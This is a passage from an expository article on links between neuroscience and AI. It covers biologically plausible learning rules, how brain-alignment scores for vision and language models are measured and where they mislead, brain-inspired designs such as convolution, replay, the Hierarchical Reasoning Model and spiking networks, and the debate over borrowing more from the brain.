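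Neuroscientists have better evidence for local learning rules, in which a connection changes according to the activity of the two neurons it joins. The best known is Hebb's rule, which strengthens a connection when both neurons are active together. On its own, this rule can't take account of whether the final answer was right. Researchers working on this problem therefore often look for local rules with roughly the same effect as backpropagation.

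Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues found in 2016 that the backward connections don't have to match the forward ones. In their method, feedback alignment, errors travel back through fixed random weights, and the forward weights gradually adapt to them. It can work even when the feedback starts with the wrong sign. In the chain above, let x be 1, the target 3 and the feedback weight −1, and let each update use a step size of 0.1:

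| Updates | w₁ | w₂ | Output (target 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | −0.99 | 1.87 | −1.86 |
| 8 | −2.41 | −0.21 | 0.50 |
| 10 | −2.75 | −1.03 | 2.84 |

At first the feedback pushes w₁ the wrong way and the output gets worse. But this makes the hidden unit's activity negative, which drives w₂ below zero. Once w₂ has the same sign as the feedback weight, the feedback helps and the output approaches the target.

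In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of a neighbouring layer, and separate error neurons respond to the difference between the predicted and actual activity. The network's activity first settles to make these errors as small as possible, and each connection then changes according to the activity and error next to it. In 2017 James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed that under certain conditions, these changes come close to those of backpropagation. In other theories, the outermost dendrites of pyramidal neurons receive the error signals, which would keep them separate from the forward signals that arrive near the cell body.

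Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found in 2018 that feedback alignment and a related method could learn to recognise handwritten digits but did far worse than backpropagation on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. A year later, Mohamed Akrout and colleagues got close to backpropagation's accuracy on ImageNet by letting the feedback weights learn to match the forward ones. So a brain could in principle learn much as an artificial network does without using backpropagation exactly. Nobody has yet shown that a living brain uses any of these methods.

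### How researchers measure brain alignment

Researchers usually measure brain alignment by predicting brain recordings directly from a network's internal activity. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 recent studies that used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood flow. Of these, 22 used this method.

For example, Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, used brain scans of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*. The words appeared one every half second, and the scanner recorded an image of the brain every two seconds. Merlin and Toneva gave the same text to a network called BERT, which represents each word as 768 numbers. They averaged these numbers over the words shown during each image. Because blood flow peaks about six seconds after the brain responds to a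 word, they also included the averages for the five previous images, for a total of 4,608 numbers per image.

The next step is to find weights that turn these numbers into a prediction for each voxel, a small block of brain tissue. There are only 1,211 images per person, so an ordinary fit could choose 4,608 weights that reproduced every recording exactly, including the noise, and still fail on new text. Researchers therefore use ridge regression, which chooses the weights W that minimise

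‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

X contains the network's activity, and Y contains the brain recordings. The first term measures the prediction errors, and the second penalises large weights, with λ setting the strength of the penalty.

Finally, the researchers predict recordings they left out of the fit and calculate the correlation between the predictions and the actual recordings. This correlation, often called the brain score, is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. Its square is the share of the variance the predictions explain, so a correlation of 0.5 means they explain 25%. No network can predict random noise in the recordings, so many studies divide the score by an estimate of the highest achievable score.

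### Networks that predict the brain

In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that, among the networks they tested, those that were better at recognising objects also better predicted the responses of neurons in monkeys' inferior temporal (IT) cortex. This area is late in the visual pathway and is important for recognising objects. They recorded from the neurons while the monkeys looked at thousands of images. The best network predicted about half of the variance in the neurons' responses that any model could have predicted. Its last layer matched IT best, and an earlier layer matched V4, an area earlier in the pathway.

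Nobody had built this match into the networks, which had learned only to classify objects. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) recounts that a network trained only on object recognition matched the neurons better than one trained directly to predict their activity. This suggested that the visual cortex had adapted to the same task, and that better computer vision might explain biological vision as a by-product.

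Networks for speech show a similar match to the brain. *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* reports that networks trained to transcribe speech predicted the number of spikes in squirrel monkeys' auditory cortex, in windows as short as 20 milliseconds. At some recording sites, they explained almost all the explainable variance. Squirrel monkeys don't understand speech, so the match must come from features of the sound rather than the meaning of words.

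For language, *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2025) compared the order in which brains and networks process a word. Three people each listened to ten hours of audiobooks while magnetoencephalography (MEG) recorded the magnetic fields produced by their brain activity. MEG locates activity much less precisely than fMRI, but it can follow changes within a fraction of a second. The study covered 22 LLMs of different sizes and designs.

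Raugel and colleagues predicted the networks' activity from the brain's, the reverse of the usual procedure. For nine layers of each network, they found the moment after the start of a word when the prediction was best. This moment came later for deeper layers. Averaged over the nine models in the main comparison, the correlation between a layer's depth and the time of its best prediction was 0.99. Untrained versions of the networks didn't show this pattern, but some trained networks that weren't transformers did.

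The correlation of 0.99 is less impressive than it sounds, because it comes from nine averaged points and would be just as high if the times at which the layers fit best were only slightly apart, as long as they were evenly spaced. But the result wasn't limited to one model. The lowest correlation in the main group was 0.85, for GPT-2 XL, and the pattern also appeared in each of the three listeners separately.

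The correlation rose with both model size and context. In a family of eight models that differed only in size, it rose from 0.44 for the smallest, with 14 million parameters, to 0.96 for the largest, with 12 billion. For another model, it rose from 0.19 when the model was given each word alone to 0.93 when it was also given the previous 1,000 words. Both gains slowed as size and context increased, and a model with 70 billion parameters did little better than one with 3 billion. Raugel and colleagues also found that better text prediction went with a more brain-like order when they gave one model more context, but not when they compared models of different sizes.

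### What a brain score can hide

A network can predict brain activity for reasons that have little to do with working like a brain, some of them technical. Brain images taken a few seconds apart look alike, so if researchers assign images to the training and test sets at random, a model can score well by exploiting that similarity. Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues showed in 2024 that this had inflated some well-known results for language models. Many newer studies largely avoid the problem by keeping whole sections of a recording out of training and testing the model on those.

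Size can also distort the comparison, because larger networks usually represent each word with more numbers. The extra numbers can improve the regression's fit even if they aren't particularly brain-like. To control for this, Lin and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained ones of the same size and design, and counted only the improvement from training. The apparent advantage of larger networks then shrank or even reversed. López-Cardona and colleagues, who describe this work, still conclude that larger and abler models tend to align better with the brain, but most of the studies behind that conclusion lacked this control.

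In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) asked what a brain score shows about how a network processes language. They used fMRI recordings of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. A multilingual version of BERT predicted activity in many of the same brain areas in all three languages, so the basic finding is not limited to English.

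But FastText, a much simpler method, predicted the brain better than BERT on average in all three languages. FastText gives each word the same list of numbers in every sentence, so "bank" has the same list next to "river" as next to "money". BERT's main advantage over older methods is that it takes account of context, but this added only a little here. For 46 of 416 brain regions, BERT's last layer held useful information that its input layer lacked.

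The scores were also very low. The highest average correlation for any brain network studied was 0.038, or about 0.14% of the variance. Recordings of one person hearing a story once are very noisy, so even a perfect model would score far below 1. Still, a neural network could score this well and differ from the brain in almost every important way.

Yang and colleagues found no sign that deeper layers matched higher levels of the brain's language system, which seems to conflict with Raugel and colleagues' results. But Yang's team used fMRI, which mainly shows where the brain processes a word, while Raugel's team used MEG, which can detect when. Yang's team also used BERT, which reads in both directions, and Raugel's team found a much weaker match in timing for models of that kind. Yang's team gave its models only one sentence of context, about 15 words on average, and used a story with simple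 grammar. These results don't rule out that models and brains process language in the same order, but they show that a brain score alone is not evidence that they do.

In 2022 Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued more broadly that most of these comparisons only find correlations, while psychologists learn how vision works by changing one property of an image at a time. In photographs, shape and texture go together, since things shaped like cats are usually furry. A network that recognises cats by their fur could therefore predict the activity of neurons that respond to their shape. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues separated shape from texture with pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly saw a cat, while standard networks trained on ImageNet mostly answered "elephant".

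Researchers can also get a match by trying many designs and reporting the ones that work. Grid cells are neurons that fire when an animal is at any of the points of a regular triangular grid, and they probably help it track its position. Several groups trained networks to track position and found units that behaved like grid cells, which suggested that grid cells are a natural solution to the problem. Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete tested that claim in 2022 with more than 11,000 networks. Most learned to track position, but few developed grid cells, and whether they did depended on particular choices about how the training represented position. The earlier results therefore reflect those choices more than they explain why brains have grid cells.

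### Why better vision networks stopped becoming more brain-like

The link that Yamins and colleagues found between accuracy and brain alignment held for several years, then reversed. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues first reported the reversal in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023). In 2025, Linsley and colleagues brought together three comparisons that show the same reversal, two using recordings from monkeys' IT cortex and one using people's judgements about which parts of an image matter.

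| What the networks had to match | Where alignment stopped rising |
|---|---|
| Activity of IT neurons, from the online benchmark Brain-Score | About 70% accuracy on ImageNet, with about half the variance explained |
| Maps of how strongly IT neurons respond to each part of an image | TResNet, a faster version of a standard network |
| Maps of the parts people use to recognise an object | A standard network trained to resist deliberately misleading images, with about half the variance explained |

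For the second comparison, they tested hundreds of networks from a decade of progress in computer vision. Of these, 111 were as accurate as people on a corrected version of ImageNet, and four were better. One of those four, EVA-02 (2023), predicted the responses of IT neurons no better than MobileNetV3 (2019).

They then looked for features of the networks that explained the differences in alignment. Among the less accurate networks, those with higher accuracy or more training data matched the brain better. Among the more accurate ones, none of the features they tested made a difference. These included accuracy, the amount of training data, the number of parameters, the number of layers, and whether the network was a transformer or a convolutional network, a design with roots in visual neuroscience.

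Linsley and colleagues think that the most accurate networks rely on different parts of an image than primates do. Their evidence comes from an online game called ClickMe, in which people taught a network to recognise an object by marking the parts that identified it. The researchers compared these marks with maps of the pixels that most affected each network's answer. The more accurate networks often used backgrounds, textures or even watermarks. These clues may help with photographs from the internet, where the same background often appears with the same object, but a monkey looking for food can't depend on them.

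To test this explanation, the 2023 study used a method called the neural harmoniser, which trains a network to pay attention to the same parts of an image as people do. During training, it adds a penalty to the usual loss:

total loss = classification loss + λ₁ × (difference between the network's map and the human map) + λ₂ × (sum of squared weights)

The penalty compares the maps at several levels of detail, from fine to blurred, so the network has to match both small features and the general area. The last term keeps the weights small. Linsley and colleagues trained six networks this way, using human maps for about 200,000 images. The harmonised networks predicted the responses of IT neurons in both monkeys significantly better than any of the other networks, and stayed accurate on ImageNet.

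This is good evidence that the mismatch comes more from training than from design. The six networks had ordinary architectures, and they became more brain-like because they learned from human judgements. The 2023 study found the same trade-off in networks trained with either of two methods that other researchers consider more biologically realistic, learning without labels and learning to resist misleading images.

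Each monkey saw only 14 images, and the researchers recorded from only 95 neurons in total, all in areas chosen because they respond to faces. The other comparisons used different images and measurements, so the reversal is less likely to be a peculiarity of this sample. But two of the three depend on a few monkeys.

Gokce and Schrimpf found that as networks get bigger, their match to the brain improves at first and then levels off rather than falling. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024), they trained more than 600 networks from scratch under controlled conditions, varying the number of parameters and the amount of data. The networks' behaviour kept getting closer to that of primates as size increased, and the paper's formula predicts a nearly perfect behavioural match for very large networks.

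The two groups agree that making vision networks larger no longer makes them better models of the visual cortex. They disagree about whether the match has fallen, possibly because Linsley and colleagues compared published networks, which differ in many ways besides size. Gokce and Schrimpf's controlled comparison therefore isolates the effect of size better, though Linsley and colleagues' is a better guide to what has happened to the field's leading networks. Networks can also behave more like people without becoming more like brains, because the fewer mistakes they make, the more often their answers must agree with those of a skilled observer.

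### Is language different?

Larger language models predict brain activity better, up to a point. López-Cardona and colleagues report that Antonello and colleagues found a logarithmic relationship, in which each doubling of a model's size adds about the same amount to its prediction score. The returns diminish because each doubling takes more parameters than the last.

In *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026) found that models with 3 billion parameters predicted brain activity as well as those with 7 billion to 14 billion, while the smallest models did clearly worse. They tested three families of models, with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, on fMRI recordings of nine people listening to stories. In one family, the 3-billion and 14-billion models did not measurably differ, and both did slightly better than the 7-billion model.

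More training text also seems to improve alignment with the brain only up to a point. Hosseini and colleagues, whose results López-Cardona and colleagues also describe, found that a model trained on 100 million words, the larger limit in the BabyLM challenge, was almost as well aligned with the brain as models trained on billions. Models trained on far more text are much more capable, so most of their added ability doesn't help them predict brain activity.

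One explanation is that more capable networks really do stop becoming more brain-like. Another is that recordings of people's brains as they listen to simple stories contain only coarse information about words and topics, which a modest model already represents well. Researchers can't tell from these recordings whether the abilities that set the best LLMs apart, such as proving theorems and writing programs, work in a brain-like way, because the people were only listening to stories. The tests also need access to a network's internal activity, so outside researchers can't run them on closed models such as GPT-6 Astra.

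### What happens when a network loses its brain alignment?

All the evidence so far comes from comparing networks that already differ in ability. Merlin and Toneva instead changed networks' brain alignment directly and measured the effect on their knowledge of language. They took three already trained models, BERT, the smallest version of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter version of Llama, and trained each one further on the text that people had read in the scanner, either the *Harry Potter* chapter or stories from the radio programme *The Moth Radio Hour*.

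The extra training had two aims. One was to keep the model good at predicting words. The other was to make its activity useless for predicting the brain. A small add-on learned to predict the brain recordings from the model's activity, while a component called a gradient reversal layer flipped the training signal before it reached the model itself. The model's weights therefore changed in whatever direction made the add-on's predictions worse. The total loss was

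0.1 × language loss + 10 × brain-alignment loss

This kind of training could damage a model for reasons unrelated to the brain. As a control, Merlin and Toneva trained other copies the same way but shuffled the order of the brain images so that they no longer matched the text. They compared a misaligned model with its control only if the misaligned model had become significantly worse at predicting brain recordings but not significantly worse at predicting words. For BERT and *Harry Potter*, six of the eight participants' recordings produced a pair that met these conditions.

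They tested the models on more than 200 datasets about grammar, meaning, word forms, reasoning and the structure of longer texts. For each dataset, they used a probe, as in the Othello experiments, to read the answer (such as whether a word was a noun) from the model. A model won a dataset if its results were significantly better than the other model's. The table shows how the misaligned models did overall. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05.

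| Model | *Harry Potter* | *The Moth Radio Hour* |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | Worse than the control (p < 0.001) | Worse (p < 0.01) |
| Llama | Worse (p < 0.001) | Worse (p < 0.001) |
| GPT-2 | Worse, but not significantly (p = 0.055) | No consistent difference |

The GPT-2 results are weaker partly because the procedure worked less well on that model. With the radio stories, it significantly reduced brain alignment for only three of the six participants. When Merlin and Toneva averaged the results over all the models, the misaligned models did worse in each of the five areas of language, but none of those differences was significant by itself. Counting wins also ignores the size of the differences, so a small but reliable advantage counts as much as a big one.

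They then reversed the experiment and trained models to predict brain recordings better. These models beat the controls in every setting and the original models in most, though the original models did better in some. The comparison with the original models is more informative because the controls' training may have harmed them. A model that beat only a damaged control would not have learned anything new from the brain recordings.

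Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for a good command of language. But their procedure may have removed information about language rather than brain-likeness itself. When someone reads a story, their brain activity depends on the words, the grammar and the meaning. A model's activity can predict the recordings only if it contains some of the same information. Making the recordings unpredictable therefore removes whatever information about language they reflect, and the test then measures how much is left. The shuffled control doesn't rule this out, because shuffled recordings have no relationship to the text, and a model can become unable to predict them without losing any information about language.

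The misaligned models could still predict words about as well as the controls, but they were tested only on text like that used in training. With so few participants, the lack of a significant difference is also weak evidence that the models were equally good.

Conversely, Oota and colleagues found that models can lose some language ability while staying about as brain-aligned as before. They compressed models by storing their weights less precisely or by deleting the smallest ones, and tested them on the same collection of language tasks. Compression made the models worse at grammar, word forms and the structure of longer texts, but most methods barely changed how well they predicted brain activity. This doesn't contradict Merlin and Toneva's claim that alignment is necessary, but it shows that alignment isn't enough and that models with similar brain scores can differ in ability.

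The experiment would be more convincing with control models trained to hide something else that depends on language but doesn't come from a brain, such as another language model's activity or a set of grammatical labels. The training would need to remove the same amount of information. If the control models lost as much ability as the misaligned ones, the damage would come from losing information about language, and brain recordings would be just one source of that information. If hiding the brain recordings did more harm, that would be much better evidence that the brain represents language in a way that networks need.

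## Have ideas taken from the brain made AI more capable?

Engineers can also deliberately copy a feature of the brain and test whether it improves the system. The clearest success is convolution, which helped networks learn to recognise images from limited data. The other evidence is weaker. Two other well-known examples existed as algorithms before neuroscientists found their counterparts in the brain, and the transformer came from work on machine translation. In the most closely studied recent case, the brain-inspired part added little.

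### Convolution

In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex each respond to light in one small part of the view. They later found that some respond to a line at a particular angle in an exact position, while others respond to the same line anywhere nearby. They suggested that the second kind combine signals from several of the first. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima used this arrangement in a neural network, the Neocognitron. One layer detected small patterns, the next still responded when those patterns shifted position, and further pairs of layers detected larger patterns.

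Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train similar networks to read handwritten digits in 1989, and AlexNet applied the design to photographs in 2012. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* calls the convolutional network perhaps the most celebrated success of the exchange of ideas between neuroscience and AI.

Only part of the design came from the brain, as AlexNet's first layer of about 290,000 units shows:

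| Design of the layer | Weights needed |
|---|---|
| Every unit sees the whole image | More than 40 billion |
| Every unit sees a patch of 11 by 11 pixels | About 105 million |
| Units looking for the same pattern also share weights | About 35,000 |

The small patches follow Hubel and Wiesel, but the shared weights are an engineer's shortcut with no match in the brain, where neurons in different places can't copy the strengths of each other's connections. Sharing reduced the number of weights by a factor of about 3,000.

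In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested whether vision networks need this structure. They cut images into patches and gave them to an ordinary transformer, in which every patch can draw information from every other. After training on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, this vision transformer did worse than comparable convolutional networks. After training on about 300 million images, it did as well or better. The borrowed structure had made up for a shortage of data, so a network trained on enough images could do without it. But in 2022 Zhuang Liu and colleagues updated a convolutional network with newer training methods and some design details from transformers, and it matched vision transformers of similar size.

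### Learning from reward and replay

Temporal-difference learning trains a system to predict future reward by comparing each prediction with the next one. Let V(s) be the reward the system expects from situation s. When it moves to situation s′ and receives reward r, it updates its prediction:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The number α sets the size of the change, and γ reduces the value of later rewards. The part in brackets is the prediction error. Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times, always just before a drop of juice worth 1. With α at 0.5 and γ at 1, the errors move from the juice to the light:

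| Trial | Error at the light | Error at the juice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 11, with no juice | 1.00 | −1.00 |

In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues saw this pattern in monkeys. At first, dopamine neurons fired when juice arrived. After training, they fired at the signal that came before the juice instead, and if the juice didn't come, their firing dipped at the moment it was due. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague described how this firing matched temporal-difference learning.

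Richard Sutton had already published the algorithm in 1988, and Gerald Tesauro had used it in 1992 to train a strong backgammon program. Arthur Samuel had used a similar method in a draughts program in 1959, and Sutton and Andrew Barto had drawn on psychologists' theories of how animals learn. So the algorithm came partly from the study of animal behaviour, but not from recordings of dopamine neurons.

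Experience replay has a similar history. In 2015 DeepMind described DQN, a network that learned 49 Atari games from screen pixels and the score. It stored its last million frames of play and trained on random samples from them. Consecutive frames are almost identical, so training on them in order would risk catastrophic forgetting. Removing replay cut DQN's average score from 317 to 10 in Breakout and from 1,089 to 373 in Space Invaders.

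DeepMind's researchers called replay biologically inspired, and it resembles how the hippocampus repeats recent experiences. But Long-Ji Lin had introduced experience replay to reinforcement learning in 1992, two years before Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton published their well-known recordings of replay in sleeping rats. DQN samples moments at random, whereas the hippocampus often replays them in sequence.

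Murray argues in *The promise of NeuroAI* that engineers usually solve the hard problems first and neuroscientists then use the solutions. Temporal-difference learning and replay mostly fit that description, but convolution does not.

### Where the transformer came from

In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio built a recurrent translation network that used a mechanism called attention to draw on any word of the original sentence. Earlier networks of this kind had to compress the whole sentence into one list of numbers. The Google researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 kept attention but dropped recurrence, one of the more brain-like features of language networks. They dropped it because recurrent networks process words one after another, which makes poor use of chips that can do many calculations at once.

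Some neuroscientists say attention was borrowed from the brain, since brains also select what is relevant. The two share a purpose, but nobody derived the transformer's version of attention from a known brain circuit. In *Why Neuroscientists Should Take Transformers Seriously*, Neuroskeptic (2026) thinks neuroscientists should study transformers as possible models of the brain, but quotes König and Negrello's observation that few neurobiologists do.

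Renato Duarte reaches a similar conclusion about recent AI in general in *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (The Transmitter, 2026). He analysed citations between the two fields and found that much of what AI takes from neuroscience is classical concepts, while neuroscience mostly takes tools from AI. The link between the fields is growing, but he thinks surprisingly little of the machinery behind AI's recent achievements comes from neuroscience.

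### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

We can't tell from history how AI would have developed without neuroscience, but an ablation can show what a feature borrowed from the brain contributes to a particular system. Researchers have done several ablations on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence released in June 2025.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, cite three features of the brain as their inspiration. Its cortical areas form a hierarchy, higher areas work more slowly than lower ones, and feedback lets it refine its first impressions. HRM has a slow module, H, for planning and a fast module, L, for details. The fast module updates its state several times while the slow one waits:

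L state ← f_L(L state, H state, input)

The slow module then updates once, using the result:

H state ← f_H(H state, L state)

With two fast steps (L) for each slow one (H), the order is LLHLLH. An ordinary recurrent network tends to settle into a fixed state, after which further steps change almost nothing. In HRM, each slow update changes the fast module's input, so the module starts settling toward a new state. After the last update in a pass, the model produces an answer and a score that determines whether it stops or makes another pass from where it left off. Training updates the model's weights after every pass.

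Both modules are small transformers, so the resemblance to the brain is in how they work together, and even that is loose. Wang and colleagues point to brain rhythms of 4 to 8 and 30 to 100 cycles a second, which implies roughly 4 to 25 fast cycles for each slow one, compared with two in the model. They call their modules conceptual abstractions that don't correspond to particular rhythms.

HRM has 27 million parameters, far fewer than any leading LLM. It learned from about 1,000 examples per task, without pretraining, and Wang and colleagues report near-perfect results on very hard sudokus and on finding the shortest path through mazes. Their most widely discussed result was on ARC-AGI-1, in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. They report a score of 40.3% (ARC Prize gives it as 41%), compared with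 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini.

In August 2025, ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reported that HRM scored 32% on hidden puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on those from the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize considered the first score impressive for such a small model and the second no real progress. The drop from 41% on public puzzles to 32% was larger than usual, but the test used only 100 hidden puzzles, and a model that had merely fitted the public ones would probably have done much worse.

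ARC Prize then changed one part of the system at a time, using the public puzzles:

| Change | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Replace both modules with one ordinary transformer of the same size | Falls by about 5 points or less |
| Allow two passes instead of one | Rises by 13 points |
| Allow eight passes instead of one | Doubles |
| Leave out the 560 training puzzles that aren't in the test | Falls from 41% to 31% |
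| Train on 30 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Falls by about 4 points or less |

The hierarchy explains little of HRM's score. The ordinary transformer did just as well with a single pass. It fell slightly behind with more passes, but nobody had tuned it for the task, and HRM used more computation. The repeated passes mattered much more, mainly during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes gained more than 15 points even when it made only one pass in the test.

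HRM is also less general than its score suggests. It trains on the worked examples that come with the test puzzles, though not on the test answers. It identifies each puzzle by a code number, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose code wasn't in its training data. Wang and colleagues compare it with an LLM that is given the puzzle for the first time, which is quite a different task.

The repeated passes could also be called brain-inspired, because feedback was one of the three features that Wang and colleagues cited. But ARC Prize points out that the Universal Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2018, already combined repeated refinement with a learned decision about when to stop. The brain may therefore have led Wang and colleagues to a useful idea that engineers already had.

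### Smaller models and larger ones

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau simplified the design further in "Less is More" (2025). Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has a single two-layer network that does the work of both modules, with 7 million parameters. Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, retrained both models with the same data and scoring. They compared them with their own recursive model, which also uses one shared network, and with a network that makes no repeated passes:

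| Test | HRM, 27 million parameters | TRM, 7 million | New model, 13.6 million | No repeated passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 50.0% | 87.4% | 98.4% | 18.3% |
| Mazes | 71.1% | 80.0% | 84.7% | 8.0% |
| ARC-AGI-1, two attempts | 40.3% | 44.6% | 59.5% | 33.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2, two attempts | 4.2% | 2.5% | 11.7% | 1.7% |

HRM beats TRM only on ARC-AGI-2, by two puzzles out of 120. Repeated passes help a lot with sudokus and mazes but much less with ARC-AGI-1.

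These models differ in several ways, so Shakhvalieva and colleagues also compared separate and shared modules while keeping the number of parameters and the training the same. Shared modules did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1. Separate modules did slightly better on sudoku and on predicting Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules turn cells on and off. The two were almost equal on arithmetic. The experiment shows that a fast state and a slow state don't need separate networks, but because both versions kept both states, it doesn't test whether working at two speeds helps.

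Details of training had larger effects. In the arithmetic test, the model had to fill in missing operators so that an expression gave a stated result. When that result was outside the range seen in training, accuracy was 71% or 18%, depending on which of the repeated steps received the error signal. The same number of steps received it in both cases.

The best evidence for the hierarchy comes from language. Sapient's HRM-Text (2026) applies the two-module design to a language model with a billion parameters. Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) report in *Mimir* that HRM-Text outperformed ordinary transformers and other looped ones (which apply the same layers repeatedly) of similar scale. They then built Mimir, a larger model of the same kind, and changed its schedule after training. Mimir normally runs three fast steps and then one slow step, and does this twice (LLLHLLLH). It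 solved 87% of a set of school mathematics problems that way, and still solved 81% with two fast steps before each slow one. With one slow step in total instead of two, it solved none, and with three it solved less than 1%.

Schneider-Kamp and colleagues caution that the model had trained with exactly two slow updates, so the collapse shows that it had become specialised to that number, not that the design is better than another. Mimir's high scores don't show that the hierarchy helps either. Its latest version averages 77.8 on seven English tests, compared with 66.1 for HRM-Text. The two have the same architecture, so the improvement must come from other changes, such as the larger size and different training data.

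Looping can also help without any hierarchy. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a 20-billion-parameter language model that applies each layer twice before moving on to the next. They report that it substantially outperforms an ordinary 30-billion-parameter transformer after the same training time. The comparison somewhat favours looping, because by their estimate the looped model does about 1.4 times as much calculation per token, which it fits into the same time by using the chips more efficiently. The result comes from the model's developers, but like the HRM ablations, it suggests that repeated computation can be useful without separate fast and slow modules.

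### Spikes and neuromorphic chips

Units in a spiking network send spikes, as living neurons do, instead of passing on a number at every step. In a simple version, a unit keeps 90% of its stored charge at each step, adds its input, and fires and resets when the total reaches 1. With an input of 0.4 at each step, it fires at the third step, when the charge reaches 1.08, and with an input of 0.2, it fires at the seventh. The firing rate therefore carries roughly the same information as an ordinary unit's output.

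Spiking networks are attractive because they can use less energy than ordinary ones. Suppose 1,000 units each send signals to 1,000 others. An ordinary network performs a million multiplications per step. If only a tenth of the units in a spiking network fire at each step, it performs 100,000 additions per step, and addition uses less energy than multiplication. But if the spiking network needs ten steps to represent its numbers accurately, it performs a million additions in total, and much of the saving disappears.

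Neuromorphic chips can make better use of spikes because they keep memory close to the units and do little work when nothing fires. The Transmitter's *How neuromorphic computing could improve AI* (2026), a podcast with Mihai Petrovici, presents their benefits as faster computation and lower energy use. Hala Point, a research system that Intel built from its Loihi 2 chips in 2024, has the same benefits. It is one of the largest neuromorphic computers, but its size is not a measure of intelligence, which depends on the network it runs.

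SpikingBrain, which researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences released in 2025, comes closer to a test of capability because it is a language model. They adapted an existing transformer instead of training a spiking network from scratch, and aimed for similar performance with fewer computing resources. Its speed on long inputs comes largely from a form of attention that needs less computation, rather than from spikes. A spiking model that matched an ordinary one while using less power would be a valuable gain in efficiency, but it wouldn't be able to do anything new.

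Spikes also make training harder, because backpropagation relies on smooth functions. Engineers work around this by treating the jump from silence to firing as a smooth slope during training. Cheaper computation could still raise capability indirectly, because a developer could run a larger model or let it reason for longer on the same budget.

### Should AI borrow more?

Demis Hassabis and colleagues at DeepMind argued in 2017 that neuroscience can help AI by suggesting new algorithms and validating existing ones. If the brain turns out to use an algorithm that engineers already have, that algorithm is more likely to be a useful part of a general intelligence. The dopamine findings supported temporal-difference learning in this way, even though they came after the algorithm. But validation only encourages engineers to keep working on a method, without improving the method itself.

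In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zador, Richards and 25 colleagues, including LeCun and Bengio, call for investment in basic research that joins neuroscience and AI, which they call NeuroAI. They propose an embodied Turing test, in which an artificial animal has to deal with the physical world as well as a real animal does. In a podcast from The Transmitter (2024), Zador also argues that engineers could learn from development and evolution how to train networks on less data, and from animals how to balance many goals at once.

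Jeff Hawkins, who also co-wrote the paper, makes a more specific proposal. He thinks the neocortex consists of thousands of similar columns, each of which learns its own models of objects, and that the columns vote on what they perceive. If one fingertip feels a curved surface, the object could be a bowl or a mug. If another feels a handle, their combined votes can identify it as a mug. His Thousand Brains Project is building a system on this principle, but its published tests mainly involve recognising objects and working out which way they face, so they can't show whether it would be good at language or mathematics.

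A common objection to borrowing from the brain is that aeroplanes don't flap their wings. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience* answers that the Wright brothers studied birds closely. It also quotes Zador and colleagues, who reply that aeronautical engineers aren't trying to achieve "bird-level" flight, whereas AI researchers do aim at human-level intelligence. That aim is a good reason to study what people can do, but a weaker reason to copy how their brains do it, since an engineer could reach the same level by another route.

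The case against borrowing ideas from the brain rests partly on the success of scaling, as in Sutton's Bitter Lesson. There is little hard evidence that scaling will soon stop working, according to Transformer. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* adds that artificial networks can use operations that biological ones lack, such as the gates that control what some recurrent networks remember. It also argues that AI advances with computer hardware, while neuroscience moves slowly.

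The computational neuroscientist David Sussillo, also an author of the NeuroAI paper, has worked in both neuroscience and AI, with almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs and a post at Stanford. The introduction to his interview in The Transmitter, *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still inform AI in the long term.

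In the vision transformer's history, structure borrowed from the brain helped most when data was scarce, and training on more images eventually made up for its absence. A robot that has to learn from its own falls and collisions can't easily collect 300 million examples. Brain-inspired designs would therefore have a better chance of showing an advantage on Zador and colleagues' embodied test than on another text benchmark.

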